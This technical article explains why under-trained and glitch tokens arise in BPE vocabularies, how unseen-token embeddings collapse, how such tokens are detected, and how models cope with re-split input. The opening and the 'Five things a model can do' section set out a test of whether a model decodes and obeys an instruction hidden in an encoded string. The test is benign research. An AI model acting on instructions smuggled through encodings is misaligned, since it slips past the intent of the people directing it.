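# How language models handle tokens and encodings they rarely saw in training

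## Tokens, bytes and the ways in which input can be rare

A large language model predicts how a text continues. It takes in text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single character, or one or more bytes. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens. Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often on other data, and usually leave it unchanged afterwards. Vocabularies of open models range from about 32,000 entries (Llama 2) to about 256,000 (Gemma). Some of those entries hardly ever occur in the model's training text, and the same is true of most possible token sequences. Researchers disagree about what happens when a model receives such input. Some expect the model to ignore it or make errors, while others have found models that infer its meaning and may follow an instruction hidden in it.

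### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language. BPE starts with the smallest units, characters or bytes, counts every pair of neighbouring units in a body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, which it adds to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want.

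Their toy example has a dictionary of four words: low, lowest, newer and wider. A dot marks the end of a word. Several pairs occur twice and none more often, so the order is partly arbitrary, but one run gives these merges:

```
r  + ·   →  r·
l  + o   →  lo
lo + w   →  low
e  + r·  →  er·
```

To split a new word, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lower" is not in the dictionary, but the tokenizer splits it into two known pieces, `low` and `er·`. A great advantage of BPE is that its finite vocabulary covers words that nobody put in it.

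The run also leaves unused entries in the vocabulary, since BPE adds entries and never removes any. After the third merge, every `lo` in the dictionary has become part of a `low`, and every `r·` has become part of an `er·`. Sennrich and colleagues noted the same effect in a footnote about their own data, where every "safeguar" had become part of "safeguard". *BPE Gets Picky* (2024) has the neater example of "entucky", which almost never occurs outside "Kentucky".

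Large vocabularies contain many leftovers. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang et al., 2026) compares how often each token appears in the final tokenization of a large English web corpus with how often it appeared at any stage of merging. It counts a token as a leftover if this ratio is low and the token's neighbours are highly predictable. By that measure, leftovers make up 4 to 10 percent of the English entries in six tokenizers, including those of Qwen, Llama 3 and recent GPT models. The exact share depends on thresholds that the researchers chose, but `_includ`, `_delet` and `_tremend` are clear examples (the underscore stands for a space). Such tokens still appear occasionally. If someone types "asssembly", the tokenizer may produce `ass` and `sembly`, and the model has rarely had `sembly` as input.

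Leftovers arise even when the tokenizer and the model share their data. Using different data produces more of them, because a string can be common in the tokenizer's data and absent from the model's. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) took the 2 percent of each vocabulary that looked least trained and tested each token with three prompts that it would naturally continue. A token failed if the model gave it a probability below 1 percent every time. GPT-NeoX's developers built their tokenizer on the same collection they used to train the model, and 10 of 993 candidates failed. OLMo's developers reused that tokenizer but trained on other text, and 178 of 993 failed. The pattern was the same for GPT-2's tokenizer. In the largest GPT-2 tested, 67 of 999 candidates failed, compared with 200 in GPT-J, an independent model that reuses the tokenizer. GPT-J's failures include `_SolidGoldMagikarp`,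 the most famous token of this sort. The models differ in other respects too, but the vocabulary is almost the same within each pair, so it cannot explain the gap alone.

One document can be enough to create a token. Land and Bartolo traced the token `BjKPZFq` in StarCoder2, a code model whose tokenizer data are public, to a single file of encoded strings. Across the models they tested, the tokens that failed typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary.

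An under-trained token is one that occurred rarely or never in the model's training data; if it never occurred, it is untrained. A glitch token is one on which the model fails simple tests, such as repeating it. Because the first term is defined by the data and the second by the model's behaviour, experiments are needed to determine how closely the two are related.

### One vector for reading, another for writing

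Inside the model every token is a list of numbers, a vector. The embedding matrix holds one row per vocabulary entry, and the row for a token is what the model starts from when it reads that token. A stack of layers then reworks the vectors at all positions and mixes in information from earlier positions. At the end, a second matrix with one row per entry, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a prediction. If $h$ is that final vector and $u_k$ the unembedding row of token $k$, the token's score is the product $u_k \cdot h$, and its probability is

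$$p_k = \frac{e^{u_k \cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{u_j \cdot h}}.$$

Training changes the two matrices very unevenly. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, derived the updates for the recurrent networks of their day, and the algebra of the output layer is the same in current models. Suppose the correct next token is $o$ and the step size is $\eta$. Then

$$u_o \leftarrow u_o + \eta\,(1-p_o)\,h, \qquad u_k \leftarrow u_k - \eta\,p_k\,h \quad (k \neq o).$$

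Each training step moves the correct token's unembedding row towards $h$ and all the other rows away from it. An embedding row gets a learning signal only when its own token is in the input. So if a token never occurs, training keeps making the model less likely to output it, but never teaches the model how to read it.

The values left in an untouched embedding depend on whether the developers used weight decay, as many do, which shrinks the model's weights a little at each step. Land and Bartolo report that in OLMo v1.7, decay brought the embeddings of untrained tokens close to zero. The first OLMo had no decay, so an unused row would keep its random starting values. Tokens that are rare but not absent fall somewhere in between. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) followed two models through training and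 found that the most frequent words lost all trace of their random start, while less frequent words kept some of it.

Some models use the same embedding matrix for input and output, an arrangement called tied embeddings. This saves memory, which matters most in small models. The Qwen3 family ties embeddings in models up to 4 billion parameters and unties them from 8 billion up. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 among the tied models and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 among the untied. With tied embeddings, a token that never appears in training still gets updates, but only from the output side, where it is always a wrong answer. Those updates change the same vector that the model would use to read the token as input.

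This pull also affects frequent tokens. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared a tied version of OLMo-1B with an untied one. After a linear alignment, the tied vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied unembedding and 0.53 with the untied embedding. Tying therefore gives rare tokens more updates, but those updates do little to help the model read them. This fits the judgement in *TIDE* (2026) that sharing the matrix does not cure the lack of training signal for rare tokens.

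### Code points, UTF-8 and byte tokens

Computers store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255. Unicode, the standard catalogue of the world's characters, gives each character a number called a code point, usually written in hexadecimal after "U+". The letter A is U+0041 and the Japanese character 日 is U+65E5. *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) defines UTF-8, the usual rule for turning code points into bytes. Code points below 128, which include the English letters, digits and common punctuation, take one byte, and all others take two to four. In binary, the first byte of a longer sequence begins with as many 1s as the sequence has bytes, followed by a 0. Every later byte begins with 10, and the remaining bits hold the code point.

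The code point for 日 is 0110 010111 100101 in binary. UTF-8 fits these bits into the three-byte pattern 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx, which gives 11100110 10010111 10100101, or E6 97 A5 in hexadecimal. Thirteen byte values (C0, C1 and F5 to FF) never appear in valid UTF-8, so a token that stands for one of them cannot occur in well-formed training text.

No vocabulary has room for every character, so tokenizers represent the rest as bytes. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) distinguish two designs in *UTF-8 Plumbing*. Byte-level tokenizers, as in OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Qwen and Llama 3, run BPE on the bytes themselves, so a token boundary can fall inside a character. GPT-4's tokenizer splits the Devanagari letter अ, whose bytes are E0 A4 85, into `E0 A4` and `85`; many other Devanagari letters also begin with `E0 A4`. Byte-fallback tokenizers, as in Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, keep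 characters whole where they can and use byte tokens, one per byte, for the rest. Gemma 3 uses three byte tokens for ꙮ, the "multiocular o", a letter known from one fifteenth-century manuscript.

Byte tokens themselves are not rare. In the small model TinyLlama, 93.6 percent of the tokens for text in Odia, an Indian language with its own script, carry no lexical content, according to *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026). A byte token can help encode thousands of characters, so it may be well trained even if each of those characters is rare.

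### A rare token, a rare combination, a rare format

All this leaves three quite different ways for input to be unfamiliar.

The token itself may be rare. Its embedding is then close to its initial values, close to zero, or, in a model that ties its input and output embeddings, shaped only by the output side. The embedding therefore gives the later layers very little information about the token.

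An input can also be rare because its combination of tokens is new, even if every token in it is well trained. This can be true of the bytes of ꙮ or of an unusual split of an ordinary word. A tokenizer always produces the same sequence for the same text, called the canonical tokenization, but other sequences from the same vocabulary can spell that text too. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `_cat`, a single token in its canonical form, which can also be split as `_` + `cat` or `_c` + `at`. Four characters can be split in up to eight ways, and the number grows exponentially with length. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) proves that a BPE sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of adjacent tokens in it is canonical. Any non-canonical sequence therefore includes a pair that the tokenizer never produces, and a model trained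 only on the tokenizer's output has never received that pair as input.

Finally, the format of the text may be rare while its rule is part of the training data. Base64, which rewrites any data in 64 printable characters, is the standard case. A given base64 string of some length has almost certainly never occurred before, but web pages and program code contain plenty of base64, along with explanations of how it works. (Text in which each character's code has been shifted by a constant may count as a rare format or as a rare combination, depending on the shift.)

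These kinds of rarity can overlap. StarCoder2's token `BjKPZFq` came from a file of base64 strings, so a string in a well-known format can contain an under-trained token. To tell which kind of rarity is involved, an experimenter has to look at the tokens the tokenizer produced.

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from treating these cases as one. On one view, a model learns what a token means from the contexts in which it occurs, so input that never occurred in training is noise, which the model ignores at best and which causes errors at worst. On the opposing view, ordinary training text contains so many word fragments, names, typos and encoded strings that models learn how text is put together. They can then work out the meaning of sequences that never appeared in training, and may act on it.

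Supporters of the two views tend to draw on different evidence. The best cases for meaninglessness are single tokens with barely trained vectors, such as those that Land and Bartolo collected. The best cases for recovery, such as those of Zheng and colleagues, are new arrangements of well-trained tokens. *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a blog post on alternative splits, shows how easily an argument can move from one kind of case to the other. It starts from the old linguistic principle that words get their meaning from the words around them, and infers that a model should give almost no probability to token sequences it never saw. It then reviews experiments in which models read such sequences fairly well. The principle may be sound for a single token that was absent from training, but it supports much weaker conclusions about a new sequence of tokens that the model has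 each seen before.

### Five things a model can do with it

"The model does not understand it" can describe several kinds of behaviour, which a simple experiment can separate. The experiment pairs a question, such as "What is the capital of France?", with an unfamiliar string that stands for "Answer in Spanish". The model is given the question three times: with the string, without it, and with the instruction in plain words.

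| Outcome | What it means | What the test would show |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | The model answers as it would if the string were deleted | "Paris", in English, as in the run without the string |
| Misread | The model treats the string as some other text | A remark about, for instance, a user name or a product that the string does not stand for |
| Disrupted | The string makes the rest of the answer go wrong | A wrong city, endless repetition or garbled text |
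| Decoded | The model recovers the text behind the string | On request, it writes out "Answer in Spanish" |
| Obeyed | The model acts on the recovered instruction | An answer in Spanish, as in the run with plain words |

A model's output is partly random, so each run needs repeating until the ordinary variation is known. The plain-words run is important because if the model does not follow the instruction in clear text, we can't blame the encoding when it also fails to follow the encoded version.

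The hardest outcomes to tell apart are "ignored" and "decoded but not obeyed", because a model that decodes the instruction but doesn't follow it gives the same answer as one that decoded nothing. We can ask the model what the string stands for, but the question may cause it to decode a string it would otherwise have ignored.

Repetition tests also have a limitation: they require the model to write the token, and training lowers the output probability of tokens the model never has to predict. In Jamba, a model from the company AI21, the marker for the start of a text served only as input. It shows clear signs of training, yet Land and Bartolo found that the model never gave it a probability above roughly one in a hundred million. A failed repetition therefore shows that the model cannot produce the token, but not whether it ignored the token, misread it or read it correctly.

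Experimenters can test the effect of unusual splits without changing any characters in the text. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tests models on the same string under several tokenizations, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from the split.

Rare tokens seldom allow such a clean comparison, because they often enter a text through errors that would disturb the model anyway. To separate the two effects, Sun and colleagues altered 10,000 quiz questions so that each contained a leftover token, mostly through misspellings like "asssembly" or stray punctuation, and gave them to two Qwen3 models. One task tested decoding by having the model find and correct the altered word. The other tested disruption by having it just answer the question. The answer score fell by 1.78 points for the smaller model and 0.98 for the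 larger. The researchers then removed the leftover tokens from the tokenizer and repeated the test with the same typing errors. The drops shrank to 0.82 and 0.29 points, which suggests that the rare tokens caused more than half of an already small loss.

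## The case that under-trained tokens carry no usable meaning

A person seeing the name SolidGoldMagikarp for the first time can split it into "solid", "gold" and the name of a Pokémon. A model that receives it as the single token `_SolidGoldMagikarp` can't do this, because its input contains only the vector in that token's row of the embedding matrix, not the letters. Unless the surrounding text explains the token, any information the model has about its meaning must come from that vector.

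Suppose two tokens never occur in the training data, and we swap their random starting vectors before training begins. No training example contains either token, so training runs exactly as before, and each token ends up with the vector that the other would have had. The final vectors therefore depend on the random start and the rest of the data, but not on what the two tokens spell. In a model trained without `_SolidGoldMagikarp`, that token's vector has no more to do with gold than the vector of any other unseen token. This argument is hard to dispute for tokens that are truly absent from the data and whose vectors start out random.

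### What training does to an unused row

In a model with separate matrices for reading and writing, only weight decay can change the embedding row of an unseen token. If $e_k$ is the row, $\eta$ the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay, each step gives

$$e_k \leftarrow (1-\lambda\eta)\,e_k.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the row keeps 99.99 percent of its length at each step. After 100,000 steps its length is $0.9999^{100{,}000} \approx 0.000045$ of the original. Without decay, the row keeps its initial value. Land and Bartolo report that the training code for GPT-NeoX and Pythia applied decay only to the weights in use at each step, so the unused rows stayed short without approaching zero.

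Unlike a deleted token, a token whose embedding row is close to zero still occupies a position in the text, and the model was not trained on nearly empty positions. Many models also rescale each vector to a standard length before the first layer processes it. This can amplify whatever remains of the vector's random initialization, so a very short vector may enter the first layer as noise of ordinary size.

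An unseen token is never the correct next token, so each training step subtracts $\eta\,p_k\,h$ from its unembedding row. The rows of all unseen tokens therefore move away from the same sequence of final vectors $h$, and because their probabilities $p_k$ are small and similar, their total updates are similar too. Land and Bartolo suggest that this is useful to the model, because if its final vectors all contain a constant component, a row that points the opposite way always gets a very low score. One shared direction is enough to rule out every unseen token, and it contains no information about any individual token.

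Adam, the optimizer that most developers use in some version, divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, found that the average squared gradient is roughly proportional to a token's frequency. A token 10,000 times rarer than another therefore moves about 100 times further for the same gradient. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the update to the correct token's output row exactly cancels the combined updates to all the other rows, so the average row doesn't change. Adam's rescaling breaks this balance, and the whole vocabulary drifts in one direction.

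When the two researchers gave all tokens a common scale, the drift almost vanished. In their smallest model, trained on 5 billion tokens, the length of the average vector fell from 67 percent to 1 percent of the length of a typical single vector. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) had already linked the drift to rare tokens, reporting that freezing their vectors during training made it milder.

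### Copying needs training too

People can repeat a nonsense word without understanding it, but a model's ability to repeat a token depends on both the token's embedding row and its unembedding row. The model has to carry information from the token's place in the input to the place where it writes, and the final vector there has to score highly against the token's unembedding row. Training matches the two rows for ordinary tokens. If a model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, training never connects the two rows of an unseen token, and it pushes the unembedding row only in directions that lower the token's score. So we should expect the model to fail at repeating such a token even if it copies ordinary words perfectly.

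*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) proves a version of this claim for a simplified transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The training set consists of examples like "A gives A", "B gives B" and "C gives C", and the test is "D gives D", where D never occurred in training. If the embedding vectors have enough dimensions, the early part of training does not reduce the error on D at all. Adding one trainable number to each attention head (a component that moves information between positions) lets the head pass its input vectors through unchanged, and the network then learns to copy symbols it never saw.

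Standard networks therefore fail to copy unknown symbols because of how they learn, and a different design can avoid this. But a network that can copy one unknown symbol still has to tell several apart.

### Why unseen tokens become alike

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, show that training works against this. Their Lemma 4.1 concerns the unembedding rows $u_i$ and $u_j$ of two tokens that never appear in the training data. After one more step of training,

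$$\|u_j^{\text{new}} - u_i^{\text{new}}\| \;\le\; (1 - \lambda\eta + \eta r^2 p)\,\|u_j - u_i\|.$$

Here $\lambda$ and $\eta$ are again the decay strength and the step size, $r$ is the maximum possible length of the final vector $h$, and $p$ is the highest probability the model gives either token in any training example at that step.

The proof is short. Decay shrinks both rows by the same factor, so it shrinks the difference between them by that factor as well, which gives $1-\lambda\eta$. The gradient subtracts $\eta\,p_i h$ from one row and $\eta\,p_j h$ from the other, so it can change the difference only if the two probabilities differ. The mean value theorem from calculus limits how much they can differ. For some value $q$ between $p_i$ and $p_j$,

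$$p_j - p_i = q\; h\cdot(u_j-u_i).$$

Multiplying by $h$ again gives a vector no longer than $r^2 p$ times the current distance, which accounts for the last term in the bound.

The bound guarantees that the rows approach each other whenever $r^2 p < \lambda$. Suppose the final vector has 1,024 entries and the model normalizes them to a standard deviation of 1, so $r^2$ is 1,024. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the condition holds if $p$ is below about 0.0001. Once $p$ is close to zero, the factor with $\eta = 0.001$ is 0.9999, the same as for the unused embedding row. After 100,000 steps at that factor, the distance between the two rows is at most about 1/22,000 of its starting value.

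The bound is conservative. If token $j$ scores higher than token $i$ in some context, it also has a higher probability, so the gradient pushes its score down harder. With small steps, this narrows the gap between them. The formula has a plus sign only because the proof does not use this fact.

The lemma also concerns only the distance between the two rows, not their directions. If $p$ were exactly zero throughout training, both rows would shrink along with the gap between them, and the angle between them would never change. The rows align because $p$ is not quite zero, so training keeps adding nearly the same small update to both while the difference between them shrinks. This matters most in models with tied embeddings, where the same row also serves as input. If all unseen tokens have nearly the same row, the model can hardly distinguish them in its input.

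The lemma covers ordinary gradient descent and SGD, but developers usually train transformers with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The evidence for AdamW is experimental. Lazić and colleagues trained small models with 100 tokens held out of the data, then compared the directions of the tokens' rows. The held-out tokens' rows were far more similar to each other in direction than the other tokens' rows were. Stronger weight decay increased this similarity, but in models that normalize the final vector it appeared even without decay.

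### Logic puzzles with unknown names

Lazić and colleagues trained ten-layer models on logic puzzles to find out how the collapse affects behaviour. Each puzzle has up to 40 rules such as "If A then B", some facts and a query, and the model must write out its reasoning before it answers yes or no. Every name in a puzzle is a single token. During training, the names came from a pool of between 150 and 9,600 tokens. At test time, the researchers used names from the pool, replaced the name in the query with a held-out token, or replaced all the names with held-out tokens.

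The standard design solved puzzles with familiar names but failed in both of the other tests, and its written reasoning shows how. In one puzzle, "enchanting" was a fact and a rule led from "enchanting" to an unseen name, so the correct answer to the query about that name was yes. The model copied the rule with "perfect" in place of the unseen name and answered no. In another puzzle, the unseen name was among the facts, but the model left it out when it copied the list and again answered no.

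The researchers then tried several remedies. In one, a variant of the one-number fix, they gave models extra attention heads that pass the input vectors straight to the output. When one name was unseen, these models did well early in training if the pool of names was large enough, but only those trained with the pool of 9,600 still did well at the end. When all the names were unseen, the models failed at every pool size, as one would expect if the unseen rows had become almost identical.

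Preventing the collapse worked better. When the researchers froze all the token vectors at their random starting values, every model learned to handle unseen names. Resetting the vectors to new random values every 100 steps also worked, given a large pool of names, the copying heads, or both. When the resets stopped after 10,000 of the 50,000 steps, the standard design lost the ability. The models with copying heads mostly kept it, even though the vectors for unseen tokens had by then collapsed to an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). Collapse makes unseen tokens harder to tell apart, but models can still do it.

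The success of frozen vectors limits the case that under-trained tokens carry no usable meaning. A frozen random vector contains no information about any word, yet the model could reason with it, because a name in a logic puzzle only has to differ from the other names, and the puzzle's rules supply the rest. An unseen token has no meaning of its own, but a model may still be able to use it as an arbitrary label, depending on how the model was designed and trained. Freezing is not a practical fix, though, because small models with frozen vectors predicted ordinary web text considerably worse than models with trainable ones.

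These models had 60 to 75 million parameters and a specially built vocabulary, so the researchers also examined Google's Gemma 3, an openly available family of models with tied embeddings. Its vocabulary of 262,144 tokens includes 99 that Google deliberately left unused for other developers to assign. In the smallest version, with 1 billion parameters, the unused tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for a random sample of ordinary tokens. In the three larger versions, the average was between 0.23 and 0.33 for unused tokens and 0.03 or less for ordinary ones. The collapse therefore also occurs in models of practical size, but it is much weaker in those with longer vectors.

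They then fine-tuned the smallest version on logic puzzles that used English adjectives, letters or unused tokens as names. The model reached about 90 percent accuracy in under 500 steps with adjectives or letters, but needed about 5,000 with unused tokens. The delay fits the theory, but its cause is less certain. Unlike the adjectives, the unused tokens have nearly identical vectors, and the model also has no experience of using them. A run that started the unused tokens from fresh random vectors would separate these two explanations. The lack of meaning is not permanent, though, since a few thousand steps of fine-tuning made the tokens usable, at least for this task.

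### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

If the theory is right, someone who has only the finished model should be able to pick out its under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo built two measures on this idea in 2024. One relies on the direction that unseen tokens share on the output side. It starts from a set $R$ of tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as reserved placeholders or bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8, and averages their unembedding rows. It then computes the cosine distance of every other row from that average:

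$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{k \in R} u_k, \qquad C_k = 1 - \frac{u_k \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\|u_k\|\,\|u_{\text{ref}}\|}.$$

A value of $C_k$ near zero means that token $k$ points the same way as the tokens known to be unused.

The other measure is the length of the embedding row, $\|e_k\|$. It needs no reference set, but it works only if the model has separate input and output embedding matrices and if training left unused rows short. The first version of OLMo fails the second condition because it had no weight decay. Land and Bartolo used the cosine distance for models with tied embeddings.

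The general drift of the vocabulary makes all rows somewhat similar, which could blur this measure. Correcting for this first, by subtracting the average row or removing the main direction that all rows share, did not consistently help. In Gemma 2B, for instance, the number of confirmed tokens rose from 3,161 to 3,310 with one correction and fell to 2,889 with the other.

Neither measure has a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo used the repetition test to check the most suspicious 2 percent of each vocabulary. One of the test's three prompts shows the token copied many times and leaves the last copy blank. They counted a token as confirmed if it failed all three.

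The best check on the method comes from OLMo v1.7, whose developers supplied counts of each token in the first pass through the training data. Both measures correlated closely with these counts across ten orders of magnitude. Land and Bartolo also ran the repetition test on all 49,575 eligible tokens, and 191 failed. The 993 tokens with the shortest embedding rows included 175 of those failures (the other measures found 177 to 179), so a token in that group was more than 500 times as likely to fail as one outside it.

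However, more than four fifths of the 993 tokens passed, so being among the least-trained 2 percent of a vocabulary does not make a token unusable. Failure was universal only at the very lowest values of the measures, where tokens had hardly occurred in training.

The share of confirmed tokens differs greatly between models:

| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Failed | Failed, as share of vocabulary |
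|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 | 0.03% |
| Phi-2 | 50,295 | 999 | 103 | 0.20% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | 639 | 32 | 0.10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 | 0.36% |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 151,646 | 2,968 | 2,047 | 1.35% |
| Command R | 255,029 | 5,012 | 306 | 0.12% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 | 0.03% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |

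All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are weak evidence of the rate in current models. They are more useful for comparisons.

GPT-NeoX and OLMo share a tokenizer but not their training data, which makes them a natural experiment. GPT-NeoX had 10 failures and OLMo had 178. Pythia serves as a control, because it is smaller than GPT-NeoX but comes from the same software library and the same collection of text, and it had 14 failures. Among the models with GPT-2's tokenizer, `_SolidGoldMagikarp` failed in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 but passed in GPT-2. That comparison is less controlled, because GPT-2 ties its embeddings and the other two don't. Still, the same string under the same tokenizer can be a glitch token in one model and an ordinary token in another, so its spelling can't be the cause.

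Data don't fully explain the failures either. Gemma 2B had almost four times as many failures as Gemma 7B, and Command R had about four times as many as the larger Command R+, though the models in each pair share a vocabulary. The larger model may have trained on more text, or its longer vectors may keep rare tokens further apart, as they did in Gemma 3. Land and Bartolo's data don't show which explanation is right. Larger models don't always have fewer failures, since Llama 2 had 20 at 7 billion parameters and 32 at 70 billion.

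### Where the tokens come from

Some under-trained tokens come from mistakes. Land and Bartolo found entries such as `nConsequently` in the Yi model's vocabulary, probably because a program mishandled line breaks in the tokenizer's data. The Command R models contain more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that the tokenizer never produces. In GPT-2, the tab and carriage return characters appear untrained, which suggests that training text was cleaned differently from the text the model receives in use.

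More often, BPE works as intended but the data are too repetitive. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) classified the least-trained 2 percent of tokens in three code models. In StarCoder2, 44 percent were full or partial names of variables or functions. In CodeGemma and Qwen2.5 Coder, which have larger and more multilingual vocabularies, most were characters or words in non-Latin scripts.

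They then trained a BPE tokenizer on code and recorded how many projects contained each merged pair. Some tokens that later proved under-trained entered the vocabulary within the first 5,000 merges. `PHPFHIR` came from a single PHP project and `chordie` from a collection of guitar tools. BPE counts how often a pair occurs, regardless of where, so a pair repeated often in one long project can be merged before pairs that appear in thousands of projects. Other under-trained tokens were widespread word fragments like `verride`, which BPE needed only as a step towards "override".

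Their remedy changes the score by which BPE chooses the next merge. In place of the frequency $F$ of a pair, the best version uses

$$F \cdot \log R \cdot L,$$

where $R$ is the number of projects that contain the pair and $L$ the number of programming languages. A pair found in only one project scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The researchers trained small models of the same design on the same body of code, one with each tokenizer, and tested the 646 most suspicious tokens in each. With ordinary BPE, 640 failed the repetition test. With the new score, 44 did, and the tokenizer compressed text slightly better than before. Those that remained were mostly fragments such as `OOLEAN` and `trieve`.

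This is stronger evidence than the comparison of existing models because the researchers varied only the tokenizer. It also shows that most under-trained tokens are avoidable. However, the models had only 100 million parameters, and the method needs data with identifiable sources, such as code.

The way BPE fills the end of its vocabulary also matters for ordinary language. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two tokenizers for Indian languages that share the first 90 percent of their entries. One fills the remaining 10 percent with more word pieces, as BPE normally does, and the other with common sequences of several words. Training with the word-piece tokenizer left far more tokens with vectors close to those of unused dummy tokens.

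A different algorithm can also discard rare vocabulary entries. *MinGram* (Land, 2026) starts with a BPE vocabulary about 15 percent larger than needed, splits the training text into as few tokens as possible, and removes the entries used least in that split. Land trained the tokenizers on one collection of English web text and the models on another, to create a realistic mismatch between the two. With BPE, 172 of roughly 32,800 tokens occurred less than once per 10 million tokens of the models' training text, compared with 9 with MinGram.

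Land's threshold also shows how loosely people use the word "rare". The models trained on 5.86 billion tokens, so a token below the threshold may still have occurred several hundred times. If so, its embedding row has been updated several hundred times, and the thought experiment about swapped vectors no longer applies to it. Finding out how many occurrences a model needs before a token becomes usable requires experiments.

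Not every token starts from random values, because developers who add tokens to a finished model often build the new vectors from existing ones. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) studies this for Estonian tokens added to Llama 3's tokenizer. Appending entries from a separately trained tokenizer produced more low-frequency tokens than continuing the BPE merges from the old vocabulary. But because the new tokens' vectors were built from existing ones, their lack of training was not always visible in the weights. Such a token may carry some meaning even if it hardly ever occurs afterwards.

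### Where the argument stops

This case concerns the vectors of individual tokens, so it gives no reason to expect trouble from an unusual sequence of familiar tokens. The swapping argument doesn't apply to tokens that occur in training. If two such tokens had their starting vectors swapped, their meanings would not end up swapped, because training would adjust each vector to fit the contexts where its own string appears.

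Lazić and colleagues also ran a small study of new combinations of familiar tokens. They built names for their logic puzzles from 26 letter tokens, all of which occurred in training, and tested the models on combinations that had not. The models handled new names of up to five letters well if the names were no longer than those in training, but one extra letter lowered their accuracy. Models trained on names of two or three letters tended to cut longer ones short, and models trained on four or five did worse when two names began with the same letters. These weaknesses have to do with the length and similarity of the names, not with the collapse of unseen vectors.

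## The case that models recover the meaning of unfamiliar input

GPT-2's tokenizer has a single token for "dictionary" but splits "dictionaries" into `_diction` and `aries`. The two words share no token, although they mean nearly the same thing and appear in similar contexts. There are thousands of such pairs, and a model that learned what its tokens spell could relate them all without learning each pair separately. Zheng and colleagues adopt this explanation from earlier research on spelling in language models.

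Ordinary text gives models practice at reading words that are split in different ways. Besides the names, typos and fragments already mentioned, even a common word can reach the model in different pieces after a change of capital letter or a missing space. A model that learns to put pieces together in general should also cope with sequences that its tokenizer never produces. *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* observes that models can still follow prompts in which every word has been re-split. If only one word had an odd split, the model could guess it from its neighbours, but these prompts have no normal context to guess from.

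### One sentence, three splits

The question "What is the capital of France?" usually takes seven tokens. The second line below is one possible random split, and the third shows the start and end of the question in characters:

```
What | _is | _the | _capital | _of | _France | ?
Wh | at | _is | _t | he | _cap | it | al | _of | _Fr | ance | ?
W|h|a|t|_|i|s| ... |_|F|r|a|n|c|e|?
```

The text is identical, but the model receives 7, 12 or 30 vectors.

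Zheng and colleagues tested both kinds of alternative. For random splits, they divided each canonical token into smaller vocabulary entries and gave every possible division the same chance. Let $W(i)$ be the number of ways to finish splitting a token from position $i$, with $W=1$ at its end. Then

$$W(i) = \sum_{j} W(j), \qquad P(i \to j) = \frac{W(j)}{W(i)},$$

where $j$ runs over the positions at which a valid piece starting at $i$ can end. Multiplying the probabilities along a complete split cancels everything except $1/W(0)$, so all splits are equally likely. If every piece of `_cat` is in the vocabulary, the token has eight splits. The procedure starts with `_c` in two cases out of eight, because the remaining `at` can stay whole or become two letters. In one case out of eight it leaves `_cat` as it is.

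### Results on twenty benchmarks

The researchers gave re-split questions to three instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to answer requests. The questions came from 20 benchmarks, 11 with multiple-choice answers and 9 with free answers. The table shows the average share of its normal score that each model kept, and its accuracy on ARC-Easy, which has school science questions with four options, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems.

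| Model | Kept with random splits | Kept with characters | ARC-Easy: canonical, random, characters | GSM8K: canonical, random, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 94.4, 92.2, 90.8 | 87.3, 81.2, 78.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 91.3, 78.7, 69.8 | 82.0, 70.3, 66.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 85.4, 48.4, 36.4 | 73.9, 50.8, 38.1 |

The best-known figures from this research, 93.4 and 90.8 percent, therefore come from the most robust model. The averages also overstate how well the weaker models do, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. A model that understood nothing would still get about 25 percent on ARC-Easy. OLMo-2 normally scores 60 points above that level but only 11 points above it with character-level input, so it loses about four fifths of its advantage over guessing. Qwen2.5 keeps 95 percent of its advantage, so its result remains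 strong after accounting for guessing.

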